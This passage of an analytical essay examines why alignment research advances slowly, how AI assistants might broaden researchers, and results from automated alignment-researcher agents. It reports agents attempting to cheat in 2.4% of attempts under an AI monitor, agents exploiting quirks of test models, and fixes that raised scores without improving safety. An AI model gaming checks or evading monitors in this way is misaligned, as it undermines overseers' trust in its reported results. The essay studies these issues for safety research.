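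Nobody has given researchers unlimited breadth, so the last column is only indirect evidence. Anthropic comes closest to a useful comparison. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams there, working on subjects from interpretability to the character of the company's models. Its researchers have access to the models, a lot of computing power and colleagues in many specialties, yet Leike and Hubinger both think the hardest problem lies ahead. This suggests that access and a broad team aren't enough. It doesn't show that Anthropic is stuck, because the hardest problem hasn't fully arrived yet. It also doesn't rule out that some ideas require one person to have all the relevant knowledge.

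Wentworth's and Hubinger's explanations both predict a lot of output and little progress on the core problems, so the fast growth in papers isn't evidence for one over the other. Funders could test the explanations by supporting capable people on those problems for five or more years without asking for interim results. If these people made progress, the usual rewards had been the obstacle. If they were as stuck as Alice, the problems were probably too hard for them, and it would be worth checking whether Wentworth's physicists did any better.

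Most of these explanations can be true together because they apply to different people. Soares describes the few who lead research, Wentworth describes the many who join it, and the other explanations concern outsiders, who lack access, and conceptual researchers, who mostly lack a framework. The explanations can also reinforce one another. When a problem is so hard that nobody can measure progress on it, funders have little except visible output to judge by, and rival programmes have no agreed way to settle which is better. The exception is Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso, who directly disagree about whether people will still be able to see their mistakes once models are more capable than people.

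The lack of a framework can also add to the burden of knowledge. In a mature field, students can learn from a textbook what to study and what to skip. Suppose an alignment problem draws on three subjects out of ten plausible ones, and each takes six months to learn. A newcomer who knows which three can be ready in 18 months. One who has to study the ten in random order will need a little over eight of them, on average, to cover the right three, which takes about four years. Jones's model leaves out this extra time because it assumes innovators always know what their area requires. So alignment researchers could face a heavy burden even if the knowledge they need is modest and isn't growing, and agreement on what matters would lighten it even if no one learned faster.

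## How AI assistance could widen what one researcher can do

An AI research assistant might help the newcomer who would otherwise spend four years learning the right three subjects out of ten. It could explain each subject faster than a textbook. It could answer questions about a subject, or write code that applies it, so the newcomer never has to learn it properly. It could also do the work of a colleague who already knows the subject. In each case, a person still chooses the question and decides what to believe.

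These kinds of help affect different parts of Jones's model, in which mastering a breadth b of a field with depth D costs (bD)^ε.

| Kind of help | Effect in the model | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Learning faster | Knowledge costs less, so people can afford more breadth | Skills that take practice, and a literature that keeps growing |
| Using knowledge without learning it | People have to learn only part of D | Unwritten know-how, and errors that outsiders can't spot |
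| Replacing a specialist teammate | Breadth stays the same but teams shrink | Teammates also have ideas and reject bad ones |

### Learning faster

Suppose AI lets people learn s times as fast. The cost of education becomes (bD/s)^ε, so people who spend as much on education as before can cover s times the breadth. If s is 2, someone who covered 20% of the circle of knowledge now covers 40%, and the smallest team that can cover the whole circle drops from five people to three. With β at 0.5, as in the earlier examples, that person also has 41% more ideas.

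Doubling everyone's breadth would be a large gain by historical standards. The number of fields per mathematician fell by about 0.9% a year between those who started publishing in the late 1940s and those who started in the late 1970s. At that pace, doubling would undo more than 75 years of narrowing.

But reading and explanation are only part of a researcher's training. People learn to run experiments by running them, and a good tutor doesn't make a week-long model training run finish sooner. If half of a newcomer's learning time goes to practice that AI doesn't shorten, AI can at most double the overall speed of learning.

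AI may also be adding to what there is to learn. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect AI search tools to lighten the burden of knowledge but warn that a surge of AI-assisted papers could make it heavier. (Ajay Agrawal also co-wrote the study of Soviet mathematics.) They cite Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that researchers who adopted language models posted between 36% and 60% more preprints, depending on the repository. If those papers contain things that later researchers need to know, D grows along with s, and if both double, breadth stays the same. If most are minor, D hardly changes, but finding the papers that matter takes longer.

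### Using knowledge without learning it

Scientists can use an electron microscope without having all the knowledge that went into building it, and an AI assistant can make some other knowledge usable in the same way, on request. A researcher who knows interpretability but not statistics can ask for code that compares a model's scores under high and low stakes, without learning the statistics behind it.

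In Jones's formula, AI assistance reduces how much of the depth of knowledge, D, people have to learn for themselves. If an assistant can supply half of D, and checking that half takes a fifth as much effort as learning it, the effective depth falls to 60% of D. People can then cover two-thirds more of the circle with the same effort. If checking takes as much effort as learning, they gain nothing.

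AI assistance could be especially valuable when the knowledge exists but the researcher doesn't know where to look, as happened to Diaconis. A tool that could read Russian and recognize his problem in unfamiliar notation might have found the Soviet papers in an afternoon. Agrawal and colleagues name several tools that search or summarize research, including Gemini Deep Research, which writes reviews following a plan the user sets, and Elicit, which can scan many papers for gaps. They also cite Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that people who search with AI draw on more diverse earlier work, although other research links AI use to a narrower range of topics.

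Agrawal and colleagues give no figures for how accurate these tools are, and even small error rates matter a lot to someone working outside their own field. If a review covers 40 papers and has a 5% chance of misreporting each one, it has only a 13% chance of getting all 40 right and will contain two mistakes on average. A specialist would probably recognize the mistakes, but a newcomer might build a project on one of them. Omissions are worse, because a newcomer has no reason to suspect that a paper is missing. A good test of these tools would therefore give their reviews to outsiders and have specialists judge the resulting research plans, rather than only count correct citations.

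In *The Agentification of Scientific Research*, the Stanford physicist Qi (2026) hopes that AI will also translate between fields. A biologist, a physicist and a machine-learning researcher may each hold part of what a discovery needs, but differences in vocabulary, methods and research culture make the parts hard to combine. An assistant that knows all three vocabularies could make this easier. Roytburg and Miller's safety and ethics researchers would be obvious users, at least where they are divided by a lack of knowledge rather than by disagreement about which harms matter.

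Qi also describes the main obstacle, which is that papers leave out much of what researchers know. They seldom record the failed attempts, the practical tricks, or how someone decided that a strange result was a discovery and not a bug, so each new student has to rebuild this know-how. Qi argues that language models can absorb some of it from human writing and from working with users, but he offers no data. Published papers are a large source of what models know about research, and they rarely include the failures. He proposes letting AI work with researchers' own software and instruments, where it would encounter failed trials directly. AI may be able to learn more of this know-how in alignment than in most sciences, because so much of the work happens in code and on public forums, where people sometimes write up what didn't work.

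Errors that a non-expert can't spot are harder to deal with. With 200 questions in each condition, the six-point gap in the concealment example was only slightly larger than its standard error of five. If the researcher asks each question five times and the assistant's code treats the 1,000 answers in each condition as independent, the standard error drops to 2.2 points and the gap looks highly significant. But if the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same question, 1,000 answers carry hardly more information than 200, and the gap could still easily be due to chance. The code runs without any warning and its output looks just like a real finding, so only someone who already knows about repeated measurements would think to check whether it treated the answers as independent.

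People learn a subject once, but they have to check an assistant's work every time they use it. If learning enough statistics takes six months and checking takes two weeks per project, relying on the assistant takes less total time for up to about a dozen projects and more after that. So it makes sense to rely on AI for subjects one rarely needs and to learn the ones that come up constantly. In a field where many questions draw on the same half-dozen specialties, researchers have a reason to keep learning at least some of them.

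### Replacing a specialist teammate

In Jones's model, replacing a teammate with AI would achieve little. Recruiting colleagues is free, and a researcher who swaps a colleague for an assistant still has the same breadth and so the same number of ideas. The gains come from avoiding work and delays that Jones left out, such as finding the right specialist, waiting for them and explaining the problem. Intel would have saved six months if a machine could have done what Faggin did. Using AI also frees the colleague to work on something else.

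*The Cybernetic Teammate* tested this kind of replacement at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. The experiment randomly assigned 791 employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side. In a one-day online workshop, participants developed proposals, such as new products or packaging, for real problems in their own business units. Expert evaluators then scored each proposal's quality from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from.

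| Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations | Everyone | People who regularly develop products | People who rarely do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 | +0.31 | +0.02 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.32 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | +0.40 | +0.33 |

One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it. Adding a partner raised quality by 0.24 standard deviations for people without AI, but by only 0.02 for people with it. The last column is the most relevant to the burden of knowledge. Two people unfamiliar with product development did hardly better than one, as one would expect if they lacked the same knowledge (though the estimate is imprecise). One such person with AI did about as well as a pair that included an experienced developer.

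The assistant also reduced the differences between specialties. Without AI, research and development staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. It is less clear that the participants' own thinking had become broader. Many kept more than three-quarters of the assistant's sentences in their final text, so the balance between technical and commercial ideas may have come mostly from the assistant.

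Several features of the experiment favour AI. The partners were randomly matched and had one day together, so they had little chance to develop the understanding that established colleagues have. Individuals with AI wrote proposals more than twice as long as those of individuals without it, and evaluators may have rewarded the extra detail. Nobody built or tested the products, so a technical mistake would lower the score only if an evaluator noticed it. On the other hand, the experiment used GPT-4, which was far weaker than the assistants researchers use now.

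Human partners still seemed useful for rejecting bad ideas. Each person or pair produced five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for the groups with AI and 20% for picking at random. The AI groups still produced better proposals, because their ideas were better to begin with. But *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that an assistant that mostly agrees may weaken people's judgement, whereas colleagues naturally object. Pairs with AI were also the only group clearly more likely than people working alone without AI to produce a proposal in the top 10%, at about 15% against 6%. If a few exceptional results matter more than the average, as they often do in research, a human partner may be worth more than the table suggests.

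A consumer goods workshop is very different from alignment research, where a partner might be most useful for noticing mistakes such as relying on a probe that someone fitted before further training made it unreliable. The fellowship experiment proposed earlier would be a closer test. Since most fellows would now use AI anyway, it would measure how much a specialist partner adds for someone who already has an AI assistant, which at Procter & Gamble was almost nothing on average.

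### Searching and judging

The finding that people with AI had better ideas but chose less well among them fits the theory in *AI in Science*. Agrawal and colleagues treat research as a search through combinations of existing ideas, in which AI helps with the search and people supply the judgement. Thirty ideas can form more than a billion combinations (2^30 − 1), but someone who knows only 15 of them can form 32,767. In principle, narrow expertise therefore rules out nearly all combinations.

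In practice nobody could look at a billion combinations. Agrawal and colleagues write the number that researchers can effectively search as

J = (2^(Aφ) − 1) / φ

where A is the number of existing ideas and φ (phi) measures how well people cope with an enormous search. They assume that φ is close to zero, which makes J about 0.69 × A, or 21 combinations when there are 30 ideas. If AI raised φ to just 0.1, the number would more than triple, to 70. Someone would still have to judge which part of the space was worth searching and whether a combination was good enough to pursue.

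Their full model has four stages: finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, generating designs to test, and testing them. At a drug company, for example, a team might arrive at a question and a promising idea about once every 20 months. If one candidate molecule in 200 works and each scientist can test 20 a month, it takes ten scientists to find the right one within a month. If AI improves the candidates until one in 40 works, two scientists are enough. Output per scientist rises fivefold, but the team makes no more discoveries, because it still has to wait for questions and ideas. The other eight scientists speed up progress only if they can find questions of their own.

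In this model, AI that improves designs or testing makes teams smaller, while AI that improves questions or ideas makes teams more productive without changing their size. Real laboratories don't always follow this pattern. Agrawal and colleagues cite evidence that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after the arrival of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because they needed people to check and interpret its predictions.

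Which stage of research AI can help with depends on the problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says a design problem suits AI when it has too many possibilities to try them all, a clear measure of success, and plenty of real or simulated data. Finding a training method that raises a model's score on a fixed test meets all three conditions. Finding out whether a model is concealing knowledge lacks a clear measure of success, because researchers disagree about what would count as success.

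Even a clear measure can mislead. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model that screens materials for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Critics said the materials it picked out had trouble binding carbon dioxide, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more." A team member answered that they had never set out to identify materials conclusively. Someone who had used the tool to avoid learning chemistry could not join that argument as a chemist could.

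The weakest part of the theory is the claim that judgement will remain a human task. Agrawal and colleagues assume this for roughly the next ten years without trying to prove it, and some of their own evidence suggests a shorter period. They use the ARC puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few examples, to illustrate the kind of guessing that people do well and AI does badly. On the second, harder version, AI scores rose from the low single digits in 2025 to 54% by January 2026, not far below the 60% they give for individual people. The division of labour they describe may fit research assistants today but may not last long.

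They also distinguish AI that *opens* a task, letting people with general skills do work that used to require a specialist, from AI that *closes* a task, helping only those who are already expert. A coding assistant, for example, may open interpretability experiments to many more people, but an assistant for theoretical work on agency might help only those who can tell a deep definition from an empty one.

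If AI makes one task easier, it can draw researchers away from another task that also needs them. Agrawal and colleagues measure how evenly researchers cover the necessary tasks with a geometric mean. Ten people split equally between experiments and theory score 5, the square root of 5 × 5. If four of the theorists move to experiments because they have become easier, the score drops to 3, the square root of 9 × 1. The shortage of theorists would then hold back research, even though everyone who moved had become more productive.

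### Which questions people choose

AI can also change which questions people want to work on. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, models this by placing questions along a line on which neighbouring questions have similar answers. If researchers know a drug's effect at 10 and 50 milligrams, they can estimate its effect at doses in between, but less reliably towards the middle. In a gap of width X, the uncertainty (the variance of the estimate) at a distance d from one end is

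d(X − d) / X

Here X is 40, so the uncertainty is 7.5 at a dose of 20 milligrams and 10 at 30 milligrams. A doctor who can tolerate an uncertainty of 8 would prescribe 20 milligrams but not 30.

In the model, AI gives people who use research, such as doctors, exact answers to questions within a certain distance of what is already known. Scientists are rewarded for how much their discoveries help these users, so they take the AI's range into account. Suppose a scientist would normally tackle a question six steps beyond existing knowledge. If AI can reach only two steps, the scientist ignores it and still tackles that question. If it can reach four, the scientist may choose a question four steps away instead, because users can then rely on AI for everything in between. If it can reach ten, the scientist goes ten steps out. Moderately good AI can therefore make research less adventurous, while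 better AI can make it more adventurous.

In another version of the paper, scientists use AI as well, which is closer to the case of a research assistant. Gans finds that this encourages them to consolidate established areas, where AI makes the work easier. An alignment researcher with a good coding assistant might likewise run more experiments of a familiar kind, even if the assistant also made an unfamiliar subject accessible. That would strengthen the drift towards tractable problems that Wentworth describes. AI could therefore enable broader projects without leading researchers to choose them.

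Gans assumes that AI is always right within its range and that everybody knows where the range ends. Researchers working outside their specialty often can't tell where that is, so they might trust a plausible but wrong answer about repeated measurements. He also assumes that AI can't extend knowledge beyond its existing limits, which is no longer true of newer systems.

### What publication records show

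If AI assistants were already making scientists broader, individuals should be publishing on more varied subjects, perhaps in smaller teams. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* looks for signs of this in 47,959 articles, about 500 a year from each of six fields between 2010 and 2025. It measures breadth as the average distance between topics on a scale from 0 to 1, where two topics are 1/3 apart if they share a subfield, 2/3 if they share only a field, and 1 if they are in different fields.

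| Measure | Period | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | 2010 to 2022 | +37.3% | 34.4% to 40.3% |
| Breadth of each paper's topics | 2010 to 2022 | −0.0144 | −0.0199 to −0.0089 |
| Breadth of the works each paper cites | 2010 to 2022 | +0.0273 | 0.0002 to 0.0545 |
| Breadth of established researchers | 2019–2022 against 2010–2014 | +0.0190 | −0.0078 to 0.0459 |
| Breadth of established researchers | 2023–2025 against 2010–2014 | +0.0327 | 0.0044 to 0.0610 |

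Before generative AI became widespread, teams were growing and papers were becoming slightly narrower. The works those papers cited stayed about as varied or became slightly more so, though this small increase loses statistical significance under a stricter calculation. Papers in computer science, the closest of the six fields to alignment, stayed about as broad as before.

The study projected each field's earlier trend in paper breadth forward to 2023–2025 and found no systematic break after 2022. Papers were narrower than projected in four fields and broader in two, and the average difference could easily be due to chance. Paper breadth and team size also did not change noticeably more in the subfields that had published most about AI between 2010 and 2018. But this comparison is a poor test of AI assistants, because a biologist can use a chatbot every day even if her subfield has never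 published a paper about AI.

Only the last row of the table suggests that individual researchers have broadened their work since 2022, and it is weak evidence for an effect of AI. More than half of the rise had already appeared by 2019–2022. The estimate also depends on the measure of breadth. The main measure uses everything a person published in the previous five years, so people who publish more have more chances to touch a new topic. Counting only each person's last ten works shrinks the rise to 0.0171. Among researchers with an ORCID, an identifier that reduces the risk of mixing up two people in the data, the rise is 0.0135. The intervals for both estimates include zero.

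Timing is an even bigger problem, because the study measures researchers by what they published in the five years before the sampled article. For a 2023 article, that means work from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of it from before ChatGPT's release. Across the articles from 2023, 2024 and 2025, only three of the fifteen years of earlier work come after 2022. Most of the apparent broadening since ChatGPT therefore happened before anyone could have used it.

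In the same study, articles published up to 2022 had greater citation impact when the researchers had more experience in the article's subfield, by about 8% for each standard deviation of experience. Greater breadth made no clear difference. This is consistent with Jones's model, in which broader people have more ideas but not necessarily better ones. But it suggests that a researcher who wants citations has little reason to use AI to become broader.

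In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present evidence on whether AI is making teams smaller. They scored 144,930 articles from the PLoS and Nature journals by how much of the text they estimated a language model had modified, then matched high-scoring articles to similar low-scoring ones from the same journal and discipline. High-scoring articles had 6.13 authors on average and low-scoring ones had 6.39, a difference of about one author for every four papers. Authors in the high-scoring group had also been publishing for slightly less time, an average of 17.6 years compared with 18.5.

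The difference in team size was almost the same in the Nature journals as in the PLoS ones, but the Nature sample was much smaller and the result wasn't statistically significant. The score is also an imperfect guide to who used AI. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of articles from before ChatGPT would count as high-scoring. Only 11% of later articles in the Nature journals score that high, so as many as four in ten of those high-scoring articles may have been written without AI in a similar style.

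Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that AI replaces collaborators. Small teams may turn to AI because they have nobody to help with the writing, so small team size could be a cause of AI use rather than a result. Help with writing is also weak evidence that AI can stand in for a statistician or an interpretability researcher. However, the study excludes single-author papers, so it would miss people whom AI has enabled to work alone. Zhang and colleagues mention other research that found a rebound in single-author papers in several disciplines.

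### Why a real effect could be missing from the records

These studies are strong evidence against a sudden, general shift to smaller teams of generalists, but they are much less informative about moderate changes. Suppose AI had made everything that scientists published from 2024 onwards 10% broader. The typical researcher in the study scored about 0.7, so new work would score about 0.07 higher. But the study scores researchers on the five years of work before each article, so 2024 is only one of the five years counted for a 2025 article, and it isn't counted at all for articles from 2023 or 2024. The average for 2023–2025 would rise by only about 0.005, well within the study's margin of error of nearly 0.03. Such a change would take several more years of publications to become visible.

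Topic labels might miss some kinds of broadening because they describe what a paper is about, not what its authors knew how to do. A paper on whether a model conceals its knowledge would get the same labels whether six specialists wrote it or one person with an assistant. The study of established researchers also requires at least three earlier publications, which excludes many newcomers, who have the most left to learn.

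Team size also responds slowly, because teams exist for reasons other than missing knowledge. A laboratory with a four-year grant for six people won't dismiss its statistician when an AI assistant can write the code. The statistician may take on another project, in which case the laboratory publishes more papers with the same number of authors on each. AI help with an unfamiliar subject also doesn't directly remove other reasons for large teams, such as shared equipment.

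Statements of who did what on each paper would be more revealing. If AI is widening what individuals can do, the same person should increasingly be listed as having designed the experiment, written the code and analysed the results. The statements wouldn't show whether that person did all of it well. For alignment, the exercise with planted errors could fill this gap. Each fellow would check a random half of the write-ups with an assistant and the other half alone. If the assistant helped fellows catch the faulty probe or the mistaken statistics in subjects they had never studied, it would have widened the expertise that matters most for sound results. If it mainly helped them find errors in their own specialty, they would still need a colleague to check work outside it.

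## What autonomous AI researchers have done on alignment problems

An automated alignment researcher needs colleagues from other specialties less than a person does, because its underlying language model has learned something about most of the subjects that alignment draws on. If narrow expertise holds the field back, such agents should succeed where people get stuck. But they also cost little to run, so they could beat people just by making far more attempts. Anthropic published large tests of these agents in April and August 2026, and in both the agents scored much higher than human researchers. On the evidence so far, the number of attempts explains more of that lead than breadth of expertise.

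### A weak teacher and a strong student

Researchers can imitate the problem of overseeing a more capable AI system by having a small, weak model teach a larger, stronger one. The weak model labels a set of examples, some incorrectly, and the strong model learns from those labels. Researchers hope the strong model will learn the task without learning the weak model's mistakes.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) and the student had 4 billion. *Performance gap recovered* measures how much of the possible improvement the student achieves:

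performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the student would get if it trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of new questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 65% has recovered 5 points of the 20-point gap, or 0.25.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. With the numbers in the example, the student would get 64.6% right at 0.23 and 79.4% at 0.97.

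The comparison favored the agents. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the people's code. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be somewhat too high.

Some of the agents' methods look like the work of a team with expertise in several fields. One, which scored 0.93, used a technique from interpretability to search the student's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to track the truth. It gave more weight to the teacher's labels where they agreed with that pattern. Then it used an idea from evolutionary search, making random changes to the student and favouring those that made the student's answers more confident and consistent.

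But another method reached 0.68 simply by training the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a slower pace. The two researchers had already tried training on confident labels alone. Getting from their version to the agents' version required only the time to try more variations, not a second specialty. Wen and colleagues also found that more complicated methods did not consistently score better.

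Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) draws a similar lesson about research taste, the skill that MATS considers so scarce. If experiments are cheap enough, agents may find by running many of them what someone with excellent taste would have tried first. This should work best when experiments are quick, as in this study, where each training run took less than two hours. It would help much less when an experiment needs a large cluster for a month.

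### Trying the methods elsewhere

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to a new task, in which the student had to judge whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. They adjusted the methods' settings but not their design. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding, about twice the best human-tuned result. The other recovered 0.75 in maths but reduced performance in coding. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

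The result in maths makes it unlikely that the original 0.97 was mostly luck or overfitting to one test. But when Wen and colleagues used one of the agents' methods to train a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, on judgements of helpfulness, it improved by only half a percentage point, which is within the margin of error. Anthropic says this was the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, the method had scored 0.78, not 0.97.

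Wen and colleagues suspect their set-up was at fault, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's opinion. That is plausible, and a single trial can't show that the agents' methods fail on large models. They also concede that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, so a high score on small models may not carry over to the systems people care about.

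### Ten alignment failures

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gave agents a wider range of problems. The ten failures included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, making up facts, revealing private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document. All ten have public benchmarks (standard tests), so a score could show whether a fix worked. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that agents are more dangerous on tasks without such a test, where flawed human judgement can let their errors pass.

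For each failure, a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked to repair an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Before the team started, four "librarian" agents surveyed the literature. One covered general methods of safety training, another covered methods for the specific failure, a third covered its causes and how measurements of it can mislead, and the fourth covered recent related work. They wrote up each method as a recipe, with the settings needed to reproduce it. The five agents could consult the survey and add to it throughout.

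Each agent then repeated the same loop:

1. It reads the survey and the team's results so far, searches the web and ranks a few possible methods.
2. It writes a short paper about its first choice, before it has any results to explain away.
3. An AI monitor checks that the code matches the paper and obeys the rules, which forbid using test data or copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
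5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent posts the result on a forum for the other four.

A team worked for up to 48 hours, or until its scores stopped rising. Each method was tested on three to five benchmarks, and its score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap it closed on each one between the untrained model and a perfect result. With two benchmarks, for example, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other would score 40%. A method that does not improve on the untrained model on one benchmark scores zero overall.

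According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues caught agents trying to cheat in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, but none of those attempts produced a reported result.

These gains depended on the tests people chose. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same failure and made the model worse on a third. Three teams working on jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests, got similar results.

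The fixes probably also made the model worse at following instructions. Instruction-following scores fell with the reported method on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 percentage points on five of them. Each drop could be chance, but ten out of ten is hard to attribute to chance. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but with a few hundred questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count.

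Higher-ranked methods did not always produce safer models, either. Chen and colleagues tested several methods for reducing deception with Petri, an automated audit in which one AI system invents awkward situations for the model and another grades its behavior from 1 (safe) to 10. The untrained model scored 7.5, compared with 5.4 for a mid-ranked method and 5.7 for the top-ranked one. On hidden instructions, the mid-ranked method also achieved nearly all of the improvement. This check covered only a few methods and two failures, but it raises the possibility that many of the later attempts improved little besides their ranking score.

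### Thirty ideas from 28 people

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose training methods. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

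The agents were also cheap. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the people earned $150 an hour. At those rates, paying a person for a full eight hours on one human idea costs $1,200, and running five agents for 48 hours costs about $960.

But the people had to submit their ideas without testing or revising them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Some of those ideas might have needed only a gentler training setting, which their inventors would have discovered within an hour of seeing the first result.

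The agents also tested far more ideas, about 150 methods per failure compared with around four from people. If the quality of human and agent ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of four ideas would on average be about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 150 about 2.6. The agents' best method would therefore usually beat the best human idea by a wide margin, even though their ideas were no better on average.

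Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods for deception closed 85% of the gap, while proposals from six human researchers closed 20% on average. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20%. The agents' best method and the best human proposal were very similar. Both trained the model to give the same answer with or without pressure, using its own honest answers as examples. The agents, which had the chance to refine their method, added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements rather than simply contradict the user.

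Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison either. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them. The paper version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), calls the human ideas "one-shot" and drops "reliably" from the title. It adds that researchers at leading AI companies might have come up with stronger ideas.

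### Whether people should choose the direction

The two studies' results seem to conflict on how much guidance agents need. In April, Wen and colleagues gave each agent in a team of nine a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each example gets. A second team of nine, without these suggestions, soon converged on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The second team still reached almost three times the human score, but the first was faster and finished with a higher score.

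To measure this crowding, Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families and calculated the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of variety. The entropy is 3 bits if ideas are spread evenly over eight families, 1 bit if they are split evenly between two, and zero if they all belong to one. It fell quickly in the team without suggestions but not in the other team. Wen and colleagues call this rapid fall "entropy collapse".

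In August, Chen and colleagues found that human guidance made no clear difference. They started 30 runs from one human idea each, telling the agents to implement it faithfully before trying anything else. These runs scored about the same as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own ideas. For jailbreaks, they also compared three kinds of team, with seven runs of each: teams with no human idea, teams whose five agents shared one idea, and teams whose five agents each had a different idea. The teams with no human idea scored slightly higher, though the difference could easily be chance.

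Teams with five different ideas began with more variety than teams that shared one idea (1.9 bits compared with 1.5), but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to 92% of methods coming from one family and 8% from another.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Wen and colleagues gave their agents broad directions, whereas the August agents received detailed proposals. In early trials for the April study, agents did much worse when they started from a long list of specific ideas, written in advance by Claude, than when they started from vague directions. Forcing agents through a fixed workflow also hurt their results, because it stopped them from running a quick, small experiment before committing to a large one. So agents may benefit from being pointed towards different areas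 but not from a detailed plan. The August agents also had the librarians' survey, which may have given them enough direction already. And Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind, so some of the gap between their two teams could be luck.

The agents in the August experiment all relied heavily on the same human-written literature, so the experiment doesn't show that human ideas are useless. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique, and on a test of power-seeking, 95% used another. Converging on one technique does little harm when the literature already contains a good answer, and across the ten failures, teams with more varied ideas did not score higher. When the literature is misleading, though, all five agents are likely to go wrong together.

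Chen and colleagues tried to break this habit by allowing agents to test only methods that another AI system rated as surprising. The agents' best methods were then more novel than the best human ideas and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri audit, the unusual method was much safer than the usual one on power-seeking but less safe on sycophancy.

Still, the agents build on one another's work, which Soares finds human alignment researchers can't do. They agree on what counts as progress because people gave them a score, and they can copy one another's code within minutes. This supports the view that the lack of a framework keeps human researchers from building on one another's work, at least on problems where somebody can supply a score.

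### What the agents needed to know

The most direct evidence about knowledge comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues reran the work on sycophancy without some of the agents' resources and compared the best results after 150 methods.

| What the agents had | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| Everything except the forum | 17.1% |
| The literature review but no internet | 29.4% |
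| Neither the review nor the internet | 20.7% |

Removing the forum lowered performance by about six percentage points, from 23.3% to 17.1%. Among agents without internet access, removing the literature review lowered it by almost nine, from 29.4% to 20.7%. At first sight, then, even a model that has absorbed much of the literature in training does better with a well-organized summary of it.

But each of these figures comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of the same set-up differ by more than the gaps in the table. Removing internet access seems to have raised the score by six points, about as much as removing the forum lowered it. It is hard to see why web access would do that much harm, and if the rise was due to chance, the drop could be too. With both the internet and the review removed, the score was less than three points below that of the complete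 set-up.

Even if the effects are real, they provide little evidence about the value of broad knowledge. The librarians collected specialized knowledge about sycophancy along with general methods and related work, and the agents had either all of it or none. The review might have helped by adding papers too recent for the model's training, or by giving the agents a working recipe when they needed it. The forum doesn't combine specialties either, because the five agents are copies of one model and know the same things. They can learn from one another only how their latest experiments turned out.

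To isolate the effect of breadth, one could give some teams a review of a single specialty and others a review of the same length that covers several. This would take many runs, about 16 of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in scores as large as the typical variation between runs.

Another experiment in the August study comes closer to testing breadth, although Chen and colleagues designed it to find out whether the training method or the training data matters more. They limited which techniques the agents could use to reduce sycophancy, much as a narrow education limits which techniques a person can use.

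| Techniques allowed | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Training on example answers from public data | 6.0% |
| Training on example answers from any permitted source | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any technique | 26.4% |

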